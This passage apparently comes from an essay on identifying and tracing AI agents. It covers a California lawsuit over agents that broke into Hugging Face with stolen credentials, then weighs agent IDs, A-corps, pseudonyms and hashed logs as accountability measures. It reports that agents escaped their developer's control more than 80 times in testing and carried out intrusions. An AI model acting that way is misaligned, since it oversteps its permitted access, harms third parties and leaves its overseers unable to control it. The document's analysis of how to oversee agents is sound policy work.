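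OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the profits from those practices, and compensation for people who suffered losses. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, so the court order would matter far more to the company.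 The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person OpenAI allegedly misled.

The suit is mainly about OpenAI's safeguards and honesty. The complaint's introduction doesn't accuse OpenAI of destroying logs or of breaking a legal duty to warn Hugging Face. Records come up because the state says it could not get them. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

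If the allegation is true, even a state with subpoena powers had trouble getting a full list of incidents from the company that held the records. A private victim would be in a weaker position, especially one that had not noticed the intrusion and so did not know to ask. Some of the 80 incidents may have had no outside victim, but outsiders can't tell how many.

### Proposals to make agents carry IDs

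In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, called for a common identity system that would cover AI agents as well as people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) compares the idea to a digital birth certificate. Cossa was concerned that agents need a lot of access to work independently, whereas agencies used to give each user and device as little access as possible. The government had no identity system that worked across all its agencies, and Cossa's office planned to start testing one in the autumn.

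The proposal concerns the government's own systems, so it is narrower than its headline suggests. An agency can order its staff to register every agent on its network and can disconnect any unregistered ones. A website open to the public can refuse unregistered agents, but it would first have to tell them apart from people.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues propose that AI agents in the wider economy act through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and appear in court. Identifiable people would own the A-corp, and AI agents would run it. Any agent holding the A-corp's secret master key could act on its behalf and issue tokens that give other agents limited powers. For example, one copy of an assistant might receive a token to inspect network settings but not change them, and another a token to spend up to $100.

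A bank or shop would check the token before accepting an order. If something went wrong, an investigator could follow the signatures from the token to the master key, and from there to the A-corp and its owners. The A-corp could not avoid responsibility by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions, because the law would treat everything done with the A-corp's credentials as its own act. In the flight case, an agency that worked through an A-corp could not blame a sub-agent for ordering business class.

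An A-corp's owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. If an A-corp with £1,000 caused a loss of £50,000, the victim could recover only £1,000 unless a court held the owners personally liable, which existing company law sometimes allows. Arbel and colleagues defend this limit as an incentive to use A-corps, and argue that making people pay for harm they could not have prevented would not deter such harm. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. They also think the law may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents.

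This scheme works best when an agent requests something the other side can refuse, such as a contract or a payment. It would do much less against break-ins. A router that accepts a default password, like those in the opening story of *How to Count AIs*, would not check for a certificate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials. A legal requirement to carry an ID would let prosecutors bring an additional charge, but only after somebody had found the owner by other means.

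A lighter option is to make model providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. An account found by a canary search would then have a verified name attached. But that name might belong to a reseller or to the victim of a stolen key, and an operator who runs a downloaded model has no account to check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the best downloadable models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Customer checks would therefore catch careless operators more often than determined ones.

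### What an identifier can reveal about the user

Flanagan, a specialist in digital identity, distinguishes several reasons a service may want to identify an agent. The service may want to know who is liable if something goes wrong, to serve the agent better, or to keep out malicious requests. It may also have commercial motives, since an agent that compares prices and pays without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models. These purposes require different information, and some, such as checking an agent's authority, don't require the user's identity.

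The main privacy risk comes from using the same identifier everywhere. Suppose one person's agent looks for affordable housing, orders medicine and checks whether they can afford to retire. Each website has a record of only one task, but if the agent gives them all the same identifier, anyone who combines the records can tell that one person is short of money, ill and thinking of leaving work. Advertising companies already track people across websites in a similar way, but an agent's instructions can also reveal what the person wanted, how much they could pay and what they hoped to hide. Flanagan worries that the information that services exchange when deciding whether to trust an agent could allow this kind of tracking even if the agent never gives its user's name.

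Compulsory registration could also shut people out. A disabled person may rely on an agent to use websites they would otherwise struggle to navigate. If those websites blocked unregistered agents, that person could lose access, and registering the agent as an accessibility aid would disclose the disability. A hobbyist or small firm would face the same paperwork as a large company. A dissident who used an agent to gather or publish information would have to choose between breaking the law and appearing in a register the government could read.

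Chan and colleagues advised services to keep admitting agents without IDs, whereas Hood wants services to refuse them. A compromise modelled on number plates, with names held in a private registry, would still allow tracking, because anyone who sees the same plate outside a clinic and a job centre knows the same car went to both, even without the driver's name.

### Hiding the name until someone needs it

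One remedy is to give an agent a different pseudonym for each service, as some login systems already do for people. Suppose the traveller's agent has the secret number 7 and uses the toy hash from the earlier signature example. It adds up the letters of the service's name, adds 7, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. "Airline" adds up to 68, so the airline knows the agent as 9. "Hotel" adds up to 60, so the hotel knows it as 1. Each can recognise a returning customer, but they can't match their records by comparing these numbers. Either could work backwards to the secret with this toy hash, but a real hash would prevent that.

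Pseudonyms make an investigator's work harder. If the agent cheated both companies, neither could tell that the other had dealt with the same agent, and a ban by the airline would have no effect at the hotel. The investigator would need whoever holds the secret to connect the two cases. Pseudonyms also protect the user less than they seem to, because a card number or delivery address can still link the two accounts.

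Another remedy is to encrypt part of the delegation chain. The airline might see that the agency's agent placed the order, but store an encrypted entry for the traveller's assistant that it can't read. A court could later order the holder of the key to decrypt the entry. But when the airline accepts the booking, it can't tell whether the entry contains a real name or nonsense unless it has further proof. The holder of the key might also lose it, or be in a country where the court has no power. Anyone who stole the key could read every entry it protects. Splitting the key between two organisations would reduce that risk, but investigators would then need both to cooperate.

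A log can also contain hashes in place of the content, but when there are only a few possible values, a reader can hash each one and see which matches. Anyone who saw the toy hash 24 in a booking log could hash "economy", "business" and "first", get 24, 9 and 6, and learn that the traveller had ordered economy. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents such guesses. The investigator then needs both the original entry and the random number. If the person who has them deletes either one, the hash can no longer show what the order said.

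All these methods leave someone able to recover the name or the content, so the rules for disclosure matter as much as the encryption. Requiring a court order or a similar legal demand would protect users from curious companies and weak claims, but getting one takes time. California served its subpoena about eleven weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out. OpenAI still had transcripts of its own tests, but a model provider that deleted customers' content after 30 days would have had none left to hand over. Investigators could prevent such losses with a quick order requiring a provider to preserve particular records while a court decides whether to release them.

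### Should agents identify themselves always, or only on request?

Hood's proposal is the clearest example of a duty to identify agents at all times, and Arbel and colleagues would eventually require something close to it for capable agents. The alternative is a duty to keep agents traceable, which lets an agent act under a pseudonym as long as someone can connect it to a responsible person when there is good reason. Chan and colleagues suggested that a trusted intermediary could hold the name. Chocron and colleagues' canary search also works on request. Flanagan's argument that authority can be proved without identity favours this approach, though Flanagan doesn't propose a particular system.

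The two duties would have helped different victims. The table also includes a duty to notify the victim, because neither kind of identification helps someone who doesn't know anything has happened.

| Harmed party | Always identify | Traceable on request | Notify the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller with the wrong ticket | Names the owner of each agent, but doesn't show which one changed the order | Could produce the order the agency received, if somebody kept it | Little use, since the traveller can see the mistake |
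| Hugging Face | Little use, because the agents used other people's credentials | Could have reached OpenAI sooner, if OpenAI had been required to search its records | Could have brought a warning, but only once OpenAI knew |
| The Australian government | Little use, unless the agent identified itself during the breach | No use until the government discovered the breach | Could have shortened a wait of about three months |
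| Customers who received fake invoices | Useful only if the operator registered honestly | Could lead to an account, if the provider still had the session | Useful if the provider noticed the fraud first |

A duty to identify agents at all times is most useful to people who deal with an agent openly and may later need to know whom to sue. A shop could reasonably ask an agent for proof of who owns it before accepting a large order, and ask for nothing when the agent only reads a page. Rules on tracing and notification would help victims of break-ins and fraud more, because these rules don't depend on an intruder's agent identifying itself truthfully.

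Tracing on request still puts users' privacy at risk, because companies have to store records before anyone knows which ones will matter. A full six-month log of a personal agent's instructions could cover its user's health, finances and search for a new job, and a thief or a dishonest employee could read it without a court order. Giving the provider only hashes and leaving the content with the user would reduce this risk, but then a user whose agent had caused harm could delete the evidence.
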